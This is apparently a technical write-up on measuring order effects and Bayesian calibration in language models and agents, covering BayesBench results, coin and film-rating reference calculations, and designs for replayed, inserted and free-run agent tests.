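Decibans measure how much evidence would justify a change in belief, but they magnify rounding near certainty. A change from 98% to 99% is 3.1 decibans, while a change from 50% to 51% is 0.2. This matters because *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* found that models that wrote their probabilities as text used fewer than 100 distinct values. A stated belief of 100% has no finite value in decibans, so the tester must set a limit in advance.

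The size of an order effect is easier to judge when compared with the effect of another change. *Order Matters* (2025) compared reordering the worked examples in a prompt with replacing them. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across orders and 1.6 points across different sets of examples, so order mattered almost as much as the choice of examples in that test.

*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the martingale test to measure entrenchment. This test cannot replace a paired-order test, because a model can fail the martingale test and still reach the same belief whatever order it sees the evidence in.

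### BayesBench

A paired-order test can show that two beliefs differ without showing which is closer to the truth. BayesBench helps with that question by comparing models with a correct Bayesian belief after each new piece of evidence, where one can be calculated. It has four environments:

- **Coin flips:** the model sees 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and predicts the next one.
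- **Film ratings:** the model sees 50 ratings from one user, judges which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts the user's rating of another film.
- **Social judgement:** the model reads about a conflict from a Reddit post, one part at a time, and judges whether the poster was in the wrong.
- **Medical triage:** the model learns a patient's symptoms one at a time and chooses among four levels of urgency.

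Only the coin and film environments have an exact reference. For a coin whose bias could initially be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, the correct probability of heads is

(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

After three heads and one tail, this gives 4/6, or 67%. For the films, the reference multiplies each user type's initial probability by the probability that such a user would give the ratings seen so far. It then averages the types' predictions for the new film. In the other two environments, the researchers could compare the models only with the Reddit verdict or the labelled urgency.

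Samanta and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. In the film task, they measured the distance between a model's probabilities and the Bayesian reference as half the sum of the absolute differences. The table gives the average across trials, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for film rating |
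|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models were generally better at recognising the type of user, but their rating forecasts were further from the reference. This may be because they were overconfident and put too much probability on a single star rating. Some gap is expected because the reference used each type's full range of ratings, while the models saw only averages.

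The coin task showed overconfidence more directly. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The prompt gave the running totals of heads and tails, so miscounting cannot explain these errors. The number of flips per message also affected the error. Qwen 3B's average error was 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten and 18.2 with all 100 in a single message. Testers should therefore keep the number of messages the same when they change the order.

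Tracking beliefs over time also reveals errors that a final score misses. In one social case, a simulated poster told Llama 70B about taking home damaged cans of beer from work although the boss had forbidden it. The model's probability that the poster was in the wrong began at 100%, dropped to zero for three turns, and then returned to 100%, which was the correct judgement.

The researchers also compared such conversations with runs in which the model only read the facts. In conversation, models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault, especially early on. For most models, the average final error hardly changed, because this bias made them less accurate when the poster was at fault and more accurate when the poster was not. Only 14 of the 100 posters were at fault, so the results for that group are less certain.

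BayesBench doesn't measure order effects, because it never presents the same evidence in a different order. In the 14 at-fault cases, 26% of the facts in the first third of the story counted against the poster, compared with 54% in the last third. A rising belief that the poster was wrong could therefore come from the evidence itself rather than its order. A tester could easily adapt the coin task by reversing the flips, since the correct final belief stays the same. The tester would also have to remove the running totals, which otherwise give the model the answer whatever the order of the flips.

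Two orders may leave the model in different states even if they produce the same final probability. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) examines how the same belief can rest on different amounts of evidence. With the coin formula, a 50% forecast could follow 2 flips or 200. One more head should raise it to 60% after 2 flips but only to 50.2% after 200. A tester can check for this difference by adding the same new fact after both orders and asking again.

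### When the agent chooses its evidence

Real agents decide what to read, so changing a fact they see early can change every fact they see later. Testers can handle this by replaying histories, inserting facts at controlled points, or letting the agent run freely.

In a replayed history, the tester writes a record of earlier steps, arranges the same results in two orders, and asks the agent to continue from each. If the agent's beliefs differ more between the two orders than between repeated runs of the same order, order changed how it weighed the evidence. Each result has to stay with the command that produced it. The agent's earlier comments must be removed or kept neutral, because a remark such as "the release looks like the cause" may make sense in only one order. This test doesn't show whether the agent would have produced either history on its own.

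Restarting from a record can also change performance. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped when researchers restarted a small model partway through its own answers, and that it dropped more when they restarted at a later point. If the prefixes were a fair sample and the settings were unchanged, the new continuations should have been as accurate as the old ones on average, so a drop may mean that the procedure changed something else. Researchers can replay the original history without reordering it as a control.

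With controlled insertion, the agent works normally, but the software supplies one fact at a set point, such as 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through the task. Gulati and colleagues used this design for missing instructions. It shows what a delay costs in practice. However, a later insertion also leaves fewer steps, follows more accumulated text, and puts the fact nearer the final decision. To separate these, the tester can run several versions:

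- To test the amount of context, add irrelevant text before the fact while keeping it at the same step.
- To test position, show the fact early in every run and repeat it near the end in half of them.
- To test lost working time, allow the same number of steps after the fact in every run.

In free runs, the tester varies which evidence the agent sees first and then lets it search as it likes. For example, one group of runs might start with the release and the other with the old servers, with both facts available in every run. This design is closest to real use and captures the whole effect, including what the agent chooses to read and when it stops. Free runs alone cannot separate those choices from how the agent weighs what it found.

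How well an agent chooses evidence is worth measuring separately from how well it weighs that evidence, and a fixed judge can help. EDB-Bio let different models choose which experimental result to reveal, but used a single model to measure how much each result reduced uncertainty. The first result reduced it by at most 0.062 bits when a model chose directly, compared with 0.023 for a random choice and 0.155 when a formula picked the result expected to be most informative. The non-thinking Ibis0 had well-calibrated beliefs but was no better at choosing results than the other models it was compared with.

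The same idea can be used to break down the difference between free runs. Suppose the server agent ends at 95% when it starts with the release and at 10% when it starts with the old servers, a difference of 22.3 decibans. A judge then reads the evidence from each run in several orders, without the agent's comments, and its beliefs average 90% for the first run and 10% for the second, a difference of 19.1 decibans. Most of the effect therefore came from differences in the evidence the agent read. The remaining 3.2 decibans could come from the order of that evidence, the agent's own comments, or a difference between the agent and the judge. Using the same model as both agent and judge makes the last explanation less likely.

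### What can make a result misleading

An agent might assume that the items are ranked by relevance. The tester can tell it that the order is random, but this makes the test less like ordinary use. Running the test both with and without this statement shows how much the agent relies on the assumed ranking.

An agent may not read all the material, so the tester also has to separate whether it encountered a text from how it responded, as in the studies of manipulation. The transcript can show that a tool returned a fact, but compaction may have removed the fact before the agent decided. Keeping only runs in which the agent read everything doesn't fully solve this, because order may affect which runs those are. A fair report gives the results for all runs as well as for this smaller group.

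The amount of text an agent has read can change along with an item's position. If a tester measures belief after one item and again after ten, the agent has read more text as well as more evidence by the second measurement. EDB-Bio's order test avoids this by always using ten items. An earlier pilot used sixteen, but only 14 of 2,000 cases had enough neutral padding for that length. Items also need similar lengths, because swapping a short alert with a long log shifts the position of everything between them.

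Finally, a short test may not predict how an agent behaves in a long task. Paruchuri and colleagues tested evidence order with three to six passages per question and did not study most agent work with tools. An agent that shows no order effect with six passages could still show one after 200 steps, when its context is nearly full and a summary has replaced the early results. A tester can check for this by placing the same facts in tasks of 10, 50 and 200 steps, with at least one compaction in the longest, and measuring the excess disagreement at each length.
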